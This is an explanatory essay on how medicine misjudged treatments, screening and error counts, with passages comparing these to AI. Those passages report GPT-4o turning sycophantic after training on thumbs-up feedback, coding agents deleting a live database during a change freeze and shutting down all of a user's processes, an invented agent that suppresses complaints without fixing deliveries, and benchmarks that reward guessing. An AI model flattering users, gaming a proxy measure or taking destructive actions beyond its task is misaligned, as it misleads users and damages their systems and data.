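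Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended putting babies to sleep on their backs in its 1955 edition and on their fronts in 1956. Spock later argued that a baby lying on its back was more likely to choke if it vomited, and might get a flattened head. Other authors repeated the argument for decades. Both sides of the dispute could cite a mechanism, but only the advocates of front sleeping, who were wrong, could also cite an experiment.

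Case-control studies, which compare babies who died with similar babies who didn't, could have settled whether sleeping on the front was dangerous. There were two by 1970, but nobody pooled their results at the time. Together, they put the odds of sudden infant death about three times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, although the true figure could have been anywhere from just over 1 to about 7 times. No further study of sleeping position appeared until 1986, even though several teams were collecting data. The books stopped recommending front sleeping after 1988, and Britain launched its "Back to Sleep" campaign in 1991. Sudden infant deaths fell by 50 to 70% in countries that changed their advice.

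Gilbert and colleagues estimate that harmful advice killed about 11,000 babies in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the figure for England and Wales crude, because it assumes that without the advice, the death rate would have been the same as it was just after the campaign. They also accept that two studies might not have justified reversing the advice in 1970. But the results should at least have prompted more research, and they didn't.

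Harm from popular advice can also be hard to detect because families who follow official advice tend to have babies at lower risk for other reasons, such as better living conditions. While experts recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, these families did so, and their babies' lower risk made the position look less dangerous than it was. In studies from before the advice changed, front sleeping roughly tripled the odds of death compared with back sleeping. In later studies, it multiplied them by almost seven. The same effect could completely hide a smaller harm.

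### Taking the harm away

The history of oxygen for premature babies shows why withdrawing a harmful treatment may not be safe. In the 1940s, new incubators delivered high levels of oxygen, which helped small babies survive but blinded many of them. According to *Oxygen diffusion kinetics, buffering capacity and phenotype*, a randomised trial then found that reducing oxygen halved the blindness, with almost the same death rate in both groups, and hospitals restricted oxygen for decades.

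The paediatric researcher Cross later compared the fall in blindness in England and Wales with a rise in deaths on the day of birth, and calculated that about 16 babies may have died for each one whose sight was saved. Neonatology on the Web quotes this calculation but cautions that nobody can prove it. A child's blindness can be traced to the oxygen, while a premature baby who dies on its first day looks like many others who died before. *Retinopathy of Prematurity (ROP)* notes that doctors still haven't settled on the best oxygen level.

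### When can we trust a mechanism?

Aronson (2016) argues in *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence* that Spock's advice shows that a mechanism may suggest a treatment but never justifies using it untested. He calls doing so "a capital mistake". He has also worked with Jeremy Howick and Paul Glasziou on why such reasoning goes wrong.

*Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) uses the heart drugs as its worked example. In the proposed mechanism, the patient swallows the drug, the gut absorbs it, the blood carries it to the heart, it binds to its target there, extra beats become rarer, and fewer people die suddenly. Scientists understood most of these links well, but they were guessing that making extra beats rarer would prevent sudden deaths.

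A treatment that depends on a chain of causal steps can fail even if each step is likely to hold. If there were five steps, each independently 90% likely to hold, all five would hold only about 59% of the time. This figure covers just the intended benefit. It leaves out every other chain of effects the drug sets off, including those nobody has discovered.

Howick and colleagues add that the body often responds irregularly to interference. Epilepsy drugs can cause seizures, and antidepressants can deepen depression. One survey Howick cites lists 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they treat. Laboratory findings may also fail to hold in people. In the laboratory, St John's wort speeds up enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids, but a clinical study found no drop in the steroid levels the herb was expected to lower.

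A plausible mechanism also makes other weak evidence look stronger. Hormone replacement therapy was supposed to protect women's hearts by improving their blood fats and reducing clots, and in large studies the women who took it did die less often. Then a randomised trial suggested that it raised deaths from heart disease and stroke. In the earlier studies, women who didn't take the hormones were also more likely to be murdered. Hormones don't prevent murder, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

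Critics of this view don't defend Spock, but they blame the lack of evidence for the mechanism. *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde, 2018) argues that the doctors in these disasters had a persuasive story about a mechanism and hardly any evidence for it. Anyone who had examined the evidence that suppressing extra heartbeats would prevent deaths would have found little. Holman's history supports this, since some experts made that objection at the time. However, it is easier to distinguish a story from a well-evidenced mechanism after the trial has failed. *The EBM+ movement* (Wilde, 2023) concedes that a gripping account can itself discourage further investigation.

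Understanding mechanisms has also helped doctors save patients whom trials alone would not have saved. The HIV drug abacavir caused a severe and sometimes life-threatening reaction in about 5% of patients, and doctors couldn't predict which ones. Researchers noticed that the reaction resembled others known to involve the immune system, which led them to a gene variant that the affected patients carried. Doctors now test for the variant before prescribing the drug. Similarly, aspirin helps people whose stroke came from a clot but can harm those whose stroke came from a bleed, and a brain scan distinguishes the two.

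Trials also depend on assumptions about mechanisms. *Mechanisms Matter* (Ratnayake, 2026) examines trials that compared surgical masks with close-fitting respirators for health workers. In two of them, investigators assumed without testing it that respiratory viruses spread mainly in large droplets, so staff wore their masks or respirators only near patients who seemed ill. If the viruses also linger in the air, both groups were breathing them in unprotected for much of the day, and the trials could have missed a real difference despite randomisation.

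The same problem arises when doctors apply a trial's result to other kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the CAST result to patients with quite different heart diseases, for whom there was no direct evidence. The original investigators had left open whether the result applied to such patients.

Demanding a mechanism before acting can be just as deadly. In the nineteenth century Ignaz Semmelweis showed that antiseptic procedures in maternity wards reduced fatal infections, but doctors rejected the finding, arguably because nobody could yet explain it by germs. Howick therefore gives priority to good comparative studies. He accepts mechanistic reasoning alone when we know every important link in the mechanism and how it behaves under treatment, and have allowed for complexity and chance. His example is a large goitre that presses on the windpipe.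 Radiotherapy shrinks goitres, and a smaller obstruction lets more air through, so he doubts that it was ethical to run a trial of whether patients breathe better. The mechanism established this benefit, but clinical studies had already ruled out most of the harm from radiotherapy.

Both camps would have wanted more evidence before prescribing flecainide to people who felt well, but they disagree about how much a well-tested mechanism should count alongside a trial. The cases here don't settle that disagreement. They show that knowing a mechanism helps much more in predicting the effect somebody was looking for than in ruling out others.

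### Approval as a surrogate

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal made sense because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer agreement to good advice. OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial separately, weakened the main signal that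 had been limiting sycophancy.

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply is a surrogate outcome. It is quick and free to collect, but it records whether someone liked the reply rather than whether the reply helped them. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

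The A/B test resembles Hampton's lorcainide trial. Both compared a new product with an alternative and found good results on the outcome the organisers had chosen to measure. OpenAI's position was worse in one respect, because it trained the model partly on approval and then judged it largely by approval. The CAST investigators had used extra beats to select patients but judged the drugs by deaths. Training also adjusts a model to the measure its makers use, which doesn't happen to a drug, so it will reinforce flattery as readily as usefulness if both earn a thumbs-up.

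This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it includes no count of people harmed, so it supports a comparison of causes but not of damage. It also doesn't show that testers' hunches should always be followed, because testers may feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and companies don't publicly explain those cases. But the unease was a reason to look for a specific fault before launch, just as nine deaths against one were a reason to run another trial.

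### When an agent's plan has the same weakness

An AI agent planning a task usually reasons from mechanisms, and often it can do so safely. Howick and colleagues contrast the human body with a toaster, whose parts do the same thing every time. Much software is more like the toaster. An agent fixing a program that prints dates in the wrong format can read all the relevant code, run the corrected version and look at the dates. It can see the whole mechanism and check the final outcome directly, so it hardly needs a trial.

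The PocketOS agent seemed to be in this position, but its account of the mechanism left out the fact that the disk also held live data and its backups. Plans are more like medical prescriptions when they affect things the agent cannot inspect, such as another company's systems or how people will react.

Suppose a shop asks an agent to reduce complaints about late deliveries, because customers who complain often leave. The agent starts sending an apology and a new delivery estimate whenever a parcel is late, and within a week complaints fall by half. The plan was reasonable and appears to have worked, but the parcels are no faster and the estimates may be wrong. Some customers may have stopped complaining because they no longer expect an answer. The agent has suppressed complaints, which predicted lost customers in the same way that extra beats predicted death.

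A person who reviews the plan beforehand may not catch this, because the agent can explain its reasoning fluently and the explanation may be correct but incomplete, as the cardiologists' was. It is more useful to ask what the shop would see if the plan were doing harm. It would see customers ordering elsewhere without complaining, so a count of complaints would miss them.

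## Why do experts intervene when waiting would be better?

The cardiologists who prescribed flecainide to people who felt well could have left them untreated. In *The case for intervention bias in the practice of medicine*, Foy and Filippone (2013) use "intervention bias" to mean doctors' inclination to intervene, whether with a drug, test, procedure or operation, when not intervening would be a reasonable alternative. A persuasive theory strengthens the bias, but the bias can exist without one. A doctor who doubts that a treatment works may still give it, because waiting exposes the doctor to risks that acting does not.

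### What happens to doctors who wait

In a survey of 403 obstetricians in Brazil, 67.5% said that a vaginal birth was more likely to end in a lawsuit if something went wrong, while 0.5% said that a caesarean section was. *Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation as a driver for the increased use of caesarean sections*, a review that includes this survey, finds that obstetricians expect patients to sue over a caesarean that was delayed or not performed, but not over an unnecessary one. The fear seems misplaced, since the review also cites evidence that unnecessary caesareans do not reduce the risk of a lawsuit.

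The same review notes that in other specialties people usually judge a harmful act more harshly than a harmful omission. Hofmann (2025), in *Addressing the overuse-underuse paradox in healthcare*, argues that doctors in general are more afraid of overlooking something than of overdoing something, and that they rarely get into trouble for doing too much. Both can be true because a patient knows whom to blame when a surgeon cuts a nerve by mistake, but has no complaint when a surgeon skilfully removes something that would never have caused trouble.

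Patients who received a diagnosis and treatment they didn't need often believe that the doctor saved them, and may even be grateful. Hofmann calls this the popularity paradox. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in everyday medicine. Most sore throats clear up within a week or so without treatment, but patients who took an antibiotic credit the drug.

Under a fee-for-service system, doctors also have a financial reason to intervene, because they earn more by testing and treating than by advising patients to wait. Every family doctor interviewed for *Medical overuse and quaternary prevention in primary care* mentioned money as a cause of unnecessary care, and some said that they or their colleagues had carried out needless tests for the fee.

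Experts also intervene to protect their reputations. German family doctors who answered the questionnaire in *Is it really always only the others who are to blame?* thought that a doctor who acts looks more competent than one who waits. They put much of the blame for overuse of medical care on patients who won't accept "wait and see", and did not rate doctors' own disregard of evidence as a main cause, though they had an interest in giving that answer. Surveys like these are good evidence that such pressures exist, but not of which one matters most.

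### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

In 1999 South Korea started a national cancer-screening programme that left out thyroid cancer, but clinics already owned ultrasound machines and offered a neck scan as an extra for $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014), in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"*, reported that thyroid cancer diagnoses had risen about fifteenfold in two decades while the death rate stayed flat.

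They attributed the rise to overdiagnosis, which means correctly detecting a condition that would never have harmed the person. The tumours were cancer, almost all of a type called papillary, but most small papillary tumours never cause symptoms.

The treatment did produce symptoms. The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* reports that roughly two-thirds of patients had radical surgery and needed replacement hormone for life. Among more than 15,000 who had operations, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a failure of the small glands beside the thyroid that regulate calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020) counted these two injuries nationally in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*. In 2012, the peak year for diagnoses, 44,174 adults were diagnosed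 with thyroid cancer, 6,937 needed care for such an injury more than a month after surgery, and 358 people died of the disease.

A rise in diagnoses while deaths stay flat doesn't prove overdiagnosis by itself. The same pattern would appear if dangerous tumours were becoming more common and doctors caught and cured every extra one. Gilbert Welch, who co-wrote the 2014 article, thinks this would be too unlikely a coincidence, because the cures would have had to match the increase exactly for years.

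*Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2016) examined the records of 5,796 patients and found that tumours under 20 mm, most of them detected by screening, made up 94.4% of the rise in thyroid cancer between 1999 and 2008. One result gives some support to doctors who doubt the overdiagnosis account: well over half of the rise was in cancers that had already spread to nearby tissue or lymph nodes. Park and colleagues reply that even some of these tumours grow slowly and cause no symptoms.

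Screening also explains why rich Koreans were diagnosed with thyroid cancer more often than poor ones. Kang and colleagues found that 26% of the richest fifth had a thyroid screening in the two years to mid-2014, against 12% of the poorest fifth. In 2012 the richest fifth had 148 diagnoses per 100,000 people, against 85 in the poorest fifth, yet their death rate from the disease was slightly lower. Rich Koreans also had less lung cancer and fewer strokes than poor ones, so they weren't sicker in general.

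Thyroid cancer diagnoses in South Korea then fell by almost half between 2012 and 2015. People often attribute the decline to a public dispute over screening in 2014, although *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* dates its start to 2012 or 2013. If screening had been saving lives, deaths should eventually have risen as fewer people were screened.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, appeared to find a rise in deaths among thyroid cancer patients. The disease killed 0.76 per 1,000 per year among patients diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. Kim and colleagues worried that doctors were now missing dangerous cases. Jung, Park and Kang (2025), who were on the staff of the national cancer registry, replied in *Clarifying the misinterpretation of case-fatality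 rate as mortality in thyroid cancer studies* that the mix of patients had changed. If 1,000 people are diagnosed and 5 die, the rate is 0.5%. If doctors stop diagnosing 500 people whose tumours are harmless, the same 5 deaths among the remaining 500 make the rate 1%, though no more people have died. The registry recorded 376 thyroid cancer deaths in 2012 and 372 in 2018, when there were about 15,700 fewer diagnoses than in 2012.

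The registry data are the stronger evidence here, but thyroid cancer is slow, and six years may be too short to reveal every death from a missed tumour. The restraint didn't last either. *Shifting Cancer Landscapes in Korea* (Jung and Jung, 2026) reports that diagnoses have been climbing again and that thyroid cancer was the country's most common cancer in 2023.

Overdiagnosed patients can't report the harm, because nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed. Tesser (2026), in *O princípio da precaução nas ações preventivas*, gives this as one reason medicine tolerates so much harm from prevention. A Korean woman whose treatment paralysed a vocal cord knows about the injury, but she may well think the treatment saved her life.

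### A good test for a rare disease

Overdiagnosis means correctly detecting a condition that would have done no harm. Screening also produces false alarms, and even a good test can produce surprisingly many. Suppose a health service tests 100,000 people for a disease that 1 person in 1,000 has. The test detects 90% of the people who have the disease and wrongly flags 5% of those who don't.

- 100 have the disease. The test finds 90 of them and misses 10.
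- 99,900 don't have it. The test flags 4,995 of them anyway.

So 5,085 people get a positive result and 90 of them are ill, or about 1 in 56. The healthy group is so much larger that even a small error rate produces far more false positives than true ones. If every positive result leads to a biopsy, and 1 biopsy in 100 causes a serious injury, the service injures about 50 healthy people to find 90 sick ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the 90 live longer or better because of early detection. For small thyroid tumours, perhaps hardly any do.

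Doctors can improve these odds with the same test by examining people first and testing only those with suspicious signs. If 1 in 10 of those patients has the disease, testing 100,000 of them gives 9,000 true alarms and 4,500 false ones, so two in three alarms are real. But Hofmann describes how doctors who rely on tests can lose some of their skill at examining patients. They then test people who are unlikely to be ill, get results they can't trust, and order more tests to settle the doubt.

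A sharper test reduces false alarms but can make overdiagnosis worse because it detects smaller and milder disease. Patients with mild disease do well after treatment, so results seem to improve. Hofmann argues that this apparent success encourages manufacturers to make even sharper machines.

### One test leads to another

A treatment cascade is a chain of tests and treatments that starts with an unnecessary step, though each later step is reasonable given the one before. Mold and Stein described it in *The cascade effect in the clinical care of patients* (1986) and warned that the chain gets harder to stop the further it runs. In an example from Welch, a doctor scanning a patient's neck arteries happens to see a lump in the thyroid. The doctor then finds it hard not to investigate, and a patient who has heard the word "cancer" finds it hard to decline surgery. When Memorial Sloan Kettering,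 a cancer hospital in New York, offered people with small tumours regular scans instead of an operation, few accepted.

In *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram for Cataract Surgery*, Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019) measured how often an unneeded test leads to more care. Cataract surgery puts so little strain on the heart that guidelines advise against a routine electrocardiogram (ECG) beforehand. Of 110,183 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, 12,408 had one anyway. About 16% of these had further tests, visits or treatments that the ECG could have triggered. Some would have needed that care regardless, so Ganguli and colleagues compared them with patients who had no ECG, and estimated that the ECGs led to between 5 and 11 extra events per 100 patients. The extra care cost Medicare up to ten times as much as the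 ECGs did.

Most tracings, then, did not lead to follow-up care. This helps explain why doctors keep ordering them, because the doctor who orders one usually sees no harm from it, and the occasional cascade of follow-up care happens in a heart specialist's office.

### Agents that guess and agents that keep going

Benchmarks reward language models for guessing, much as fees reward doctors for ordering unnecessary tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.6 points, and a model tuned to the benchmark would learn to answer "I don't know" instead.

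Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reports how often each model guesses on factual questions it can't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The models ran at different effort settings, which makes the comparison less reliable, but a range from 4% to 59% suggests that developers can reduce guessing.

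A wrong guess on a quiz question does little damage, but an agent can act on its guess, as the one at PocketOS apparently did. Some agents have acted when told to do nothing. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin, who was building an app with Replit's coding agent, declared a freeze on all changes. By his account, the agent deleted the app's live database anyway. Other agents do more than their task requires, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it shut down all its user's processes because one seemed broken.

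Something like a treatment cascade also occurs in software. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) repeatedly asked a language model to improve pieces of code. After five rounds, the number of critical security flaws had risen by 37.6%. The experiment is evidence that repeated repair can do harm, but it is weaker evidence that today's agents would choose to keep repairing, because the researchers made that choice and models have improved a great deal since.

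Unrequested repairs deserve a stricter standard than requested ones, for a reason that the physician David Sackett, quoted by Tesser, gave about preventive medicine. When sick patients came to him for help, Sackett promised only to do his best. But a doctor who approaches healthy people and urges them to accept a test or a drug is promising that they will be better off on average, and Sackett thought that only randomised trials could justify that promise. An agent that fixes the bug its user reported is like the doctor whose patient came for help. If it also rewrites three files that were working, it is acting like the doctor who approaches healthy people, usually with no evidence beyond its own opinion of the code.

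The comparison with doctors doesn't hold for blame. An agent can't be sued and collects no fee, and users do get angry about what agents do, as Crane did. But Crane was angry about an obvious deletion, and a needless rewrite that happens to work will probably earn a thumbs-up. The pressure on agents to act comes through training and through customers, who may drop an agent that keeps stopping to ask.

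### More defects found, more false alarms

Doctors who lower the threshold for calling something abnormal find more disease and raise more false alarms. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in AI models reviewing documents. Fukui planted 16 contradictions in four long documents. In one contract, for example, one section sends all disputes to arbitration and another sends some of them to a Tokyo court. Neither section is wrong alone, so a reviewer has to compare them to find the contradiction.

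Ten model settings reviewed the documents in two ways. In one, a single agent read everything. In the other, five agents each read some of the sections without knowing about the rest, and the system combined their reviews into one report. Nine of the ten settings could do the task with a single agent, missing 21% to 38% of the contradictions. With the work split among five agents, those nine missed 74% to 100%.

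With the work split, Fukui compared the five Anthropic settings in order of release. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed 94.4% of the contradictions and raised false alarms in 1.0% of checks on clean versions of the documents. The newest, Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning, missed 73.8% and raised false alarms in 9.4%. The other companies' models had false-alarm rates between 0 and 3.1%.

To interpret this, Fukui separated sensitivity, which is how well a model distinguishes faulty documents from clean ones, from the criterion, which is how much evidence it needs before it reports a fault. Between the oldest setting and the newest, sensitivity rose only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.66, while the criterion fell from 1.86 to 0.96. On these figures, the newest model found more faults mainly because it needed less evidence to report one. When a single agent read the whole document, it missed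 slightly more faults than the oldest one had.

Fukui credits the change to Anthropic's alignment training, the part of training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. This cause is hard to establish because successive models differ in many other ways, and the last two settings are the same model with extended reasoning off and on. The trend is also less steady than he suggests, with sensitivity dropping to 0.12 in the middle of the series, and he worked out the two quantities after seeing the results. The raw counts are more reliable. Anthropic's models raised 21 false alarms in 480 checks, while the other developers' models raised 3 in 480.

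Whether the newer model is better depends on how common contradictions are. If 100 of 10,000 checks concerned a real contradiction, then at Fukui's rates the newest setting would find about 26 of them and raise about 930 false alarms, while the oldest would find 5 or 6 and raise about 100. A lawyer with a week to review a large contract before signing might prefer the newest setting. Someone who has an agent check every routine invoice and fix whatever it flags should worry about the 930 false alarms.

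### Waiting has an error rate too

In Fukui's study, the models that flagged the least missed every contradiction once the work was split. They raised no false alarms, and their reports read as though someone had checked the whole document. A client who signed relying on such a report would have been harmed by the models' restraint.

Medicine has the same problem. Hofmann describes health systems that do too much of what is useless and too little of what works. He cites a World Health Organization estimate that 20 to 40% of the world's health spending is wasted, and evidence that doctors underuse beta-blockers, a cheap and effective type of drug, in heart failure. Overuse causes some of the underuse, since a needless scan delays the scan of someone who needs one. Campaigns against unnecessary care also can't simply aim for less care, because some thyroid tumours do kill, and if an obstetrician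 waits too long to operate, the baby can die.

A low guessing rate can mislead in a similar way, because a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%. In an invented example, two models each face 100 questions. The first answers 60 correctly, guesses wrongly on 24 and declines 16. The second answers 40 correctly, guesses wrongly on 2 and declines 58. A pharmacist checking doses would want the second model, while a novelist looking for plausible period details might prefer the first.

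If somebody can estimate the stakes, an agent can calculate how confident it should be before acting. Let B be the benefit if the action is right, H the harm if it is wrong, and p the probability that it is right. Acting is better than doing nothing when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p is greater than H ÷ (B + H).

Suppose an agent tidying a disk finds a file that looks like junk. If deleting junk saves the user a minute and deleting something important loses ten hours of work, the agent should be more than 99.8% sure the file is junk before deleting it. Now suppose the agent is deciding whether to remind the user about a meeting. If a useful reminder saves half an hour and a useless one wastes a minute, it should send the reminder even if there is only a 4% chance that the user has forgotten. The agent therefore shouldn't require the same confidence for both actions.

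Asking first is often the best choice, but it has drawbacks. If the user would need two minutes to look at the file and answer, deleting it isn't worth the interruption, and the agent should leave the file alone. If the agent is halfway through moving a company's records at midnight and the only person who can answer is asleep, stopping to ask may leave the records split between two systems until morning.

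## How is medical harm counted, and can AI accidents be counted the same way?

To decide how freely an AI agent should act, its user needs some idea of how often its actions do harm. Researchers have studied this question in hospitals for decades, but their estimates of annual deaths from medical error in US hospitals still range from about 7,000 to more than 250,000. Most of that range comes from what the researchers chose to count and how they extrapolated from it. Anyone counting accidents by AI agents will have to make the same choices.

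### Reading 30,000 hospital records

The Harvard Medical Practice Study measured adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care and not by the disease. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) describes the method. The team randomly sampled about 30,000 patient records for 1984 from 51 hospitals in New York State. Nurses and records analysts screened them for signs of a possible adverse event and flagged about a quarter. Two doctors then independently read each flagged record and scored, on a six-point scale, how confident they were that treatment had caused an injury. To count, an injury had to prolong the patient's stay or leave a disability at discharge.

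On this definition, 3.7% of admissions involved an adverse event, and 13.6% of those events contributed to a death. The doctors attributed 27.6% of adverse events to negligence.

When a second team re-read the flagged records at two of the hospitals, it agreed with the first about negligence 93% of the time. Chance could explain much of that agreement, because negligence was rare, and two reviewers who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree even if they are guessing. A statistic called kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when reviewers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. The reviewers agreed fairly well on whether treatment had caused an injury (a kappa of 0.61), but much less well on whether there had been negligence (0.24). A kappa of 0.24 with 93% agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 91% agreement.

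### From 98,000 deaths to 251,454

The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (1999) made these findings famous by announcing that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, had not done a new study. It scaled up the New York results and those of a similar study in Colorado and Utah to all 33.6 million US hospital admissions in 1997. The higher figure is easy to reproduce with one more number, from Leape, Brennan and Laird (1991), in *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients*, who found errors in 58% of the New York adverse events:

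- 3.7% of 33.6 million admissions is about 1.24 million adverse events.
- 13.6% of those is about 169,000 deaths.
- 58% of those is about 98,000 deaths involving error.

The last step assumes that errors are as common in fatal cases as in nonfatal ones, and that a patient who died after an error would have lived without it. The lower estimate is lower mainly because only 6.6% of adverse events in Colorado and Utah led to death. *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, a review of the evidence, accepted the rates of adverse events but found that the number of preventable deaths was the least well supported of the Institute's claims. The original studies had not defined a preventable adverse event.

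In *Medical error*, Makary and Daniel (2016) raised the estimate to 251,454 deaths a year, which would make error the third leading cause of death in the United States. They argued that official statistics omit it because death certificates record diseases. In their example, a young woman recovering well from a transplant went back to hospital with vague complaints and had a series of tests, some of them unnecessary. During one test, a needle grazed her liver. She died of the bleeding days later, and her death certificate listed the cause as cardiovascular.

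Such deaths happen, but the example doesn't show how often. Makary and Daniel got their figure by averaging four earlier estimates. One came from three hospitals, where 9 of 795 patients had died after an adverse event. Applying that rate to 35.4 million admissions gave 400,201 deaths, so each death in the sample represented about 44,000 nationally. Another sample of the same size could easily have contained 5 or 14 such deaths, which would have made the national figure 222,000 or 623,000.

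Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2016), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, object that most of these studies had no method for deciding whether an injury had killed the patient. They imagine a man in intensive care whose organs are failing. He gets an antibiotic he is known to be allergic to and develops a rash. The doctors change the drug, and a week later he dies of organ failure. The allergic reaction was a preventable adverse event, but it didn't cause his death.

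They also criticise how the four estimates were scaled up to all US hospital stays. Two of the four came from Medicare patients, few of whom give birth, while about a tenth of all US hospital stays are for births. Roughly 700,000 people die in US hospitals each year, so the new total would mean that error accounts for more than a third of those deaths, a share few doctors would recognise from their own wards.

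### Would the patient have lived?

A more direct method is to have doctors review the records of patients who died in hospital and judge which deaths were preventable. In *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients*, Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues (2020) pooled eight such studies, covering 12,503 deaths. The reviewers judged 3.1% of the deaths preventable, which would be about 22,000 a year in the United States.

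Three of the four estimates that Makary and Daniel averaged rested on 14 deaths or fewer. The estimate of 22,000 draws on thousands, and its reviewers answered the right question, but none of its eight studies was American. Reviewers also counted a death only if better care would more likely than not have prevented it. If ten patients each had a 30% chance of being saved, poor care caused about three deaths, but this method counts none. It can also overcount, by including all ten when each had a 60% chance. Records may not reveal a missed diagnosis either, because US hospitals do few autopsies. Shojania has estimated that about 5% of US hospital deaths involve a missed diagnosis that might have changed the outcome. The true figure could therefore be well above 22,000, but it is hard to see how it could reach 250,000.

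Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had shown in 2001 how much the answer depends on how strictly the question is put. Doctors reviewed 111 deaths at seven US hospitals for military veterans. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* gives the first two results below, and Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, gives the third:

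- Optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths.
- 6% were probably or definitely preventable.
- In 0.5%, the patient would have survived intact for three months with better care.

Among the 111 patients, that is about 25 deaths, then 7, then roughly half a death. The last figure is a fraction because the method combined several reviewers' probability judgements. Newspapers used the study to announce a new national toll of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths.

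Leape, who had worked on the Harvard study and sat on the Institute's committee, was furious. He pointed out that the 0.5% came from judgements about just seven patients, who weren't chosen to represent the country, and that the 6% was close to the Harvard study's 8%. He also thought it ethically indefensible to discount an error because the patient was dying anyway. Hayward, quoted in *Patient Safety Alert*, thought the study generally supported the view that the problem was big, and warned against sensationalising it.

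Whether it matters how long a patient would otherwise have lived depends on the purpose of the count. If a hospital wants to find a dangerous procedure, a mistake that hastens a death by three days is as informative as one that kills a healthy person. But the Institute had compared deaths from medical error with deaths from car crashes and breast cancer, and that comparison depends on how long the victims would otherwise have lived. Rodwin and colleagues estimate that about 7,150 preventable deaths a year occur among patients expected to live more than three months.

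### From blaming people to examining systems

Leape thought the death count had overshadowed the Institute's main message, that most errors come from faulty systems and not from reckless people. The Institute's example was hospital wards that stocked certain drugs at full strength, though they are toxic unless diluted. Sooner or later somebody forgets to dilute one, and firing that person leaves the drug on the ward for someone else to make the same mistake, much as blaming the PocketOS agent would have left a token with unrestricted access in a file.

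This was a large change for a profession that trained its members to see mistakes as carelessness. The Institute wanted hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries to the authorities, and to share less serious errors confidentially so that others could learn from them. It said anything less than halving errors within five years would be irresponsible.

Hospitals are still not good at noticing harm, though. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had reviewers find harm in the records of Medicare patients, then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had picked it up. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that in many of the missed cases, staff hadn't considered the event to be harm. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the hospitals had definitely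 captured 94 of 266 events. Among the 48 captured events with enough information to judge how the hospitals responded, they had investigated 17 and changed something after 11.

Legal duties to report didn't fix this. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 captured events to the authorities, and they reported 5. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that a national programme for pooling lessons between hospitals has also fallen short.

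### Has hospital care become safer?

*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023) revisited the Harvard study's question using a sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. It found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of admissions, compared with 3.7% in the Harvard study. Reviewers judged 22.7% of the events preventable, and 1% of admissions involved a preventable event that was serious or worse. Seven patients died after adverse events, and one of those deaths was preventable. Makary and Daniel's method of extrapolation would turn that one death into an estimate of about 12,600 preventable deaths a year nationwide.

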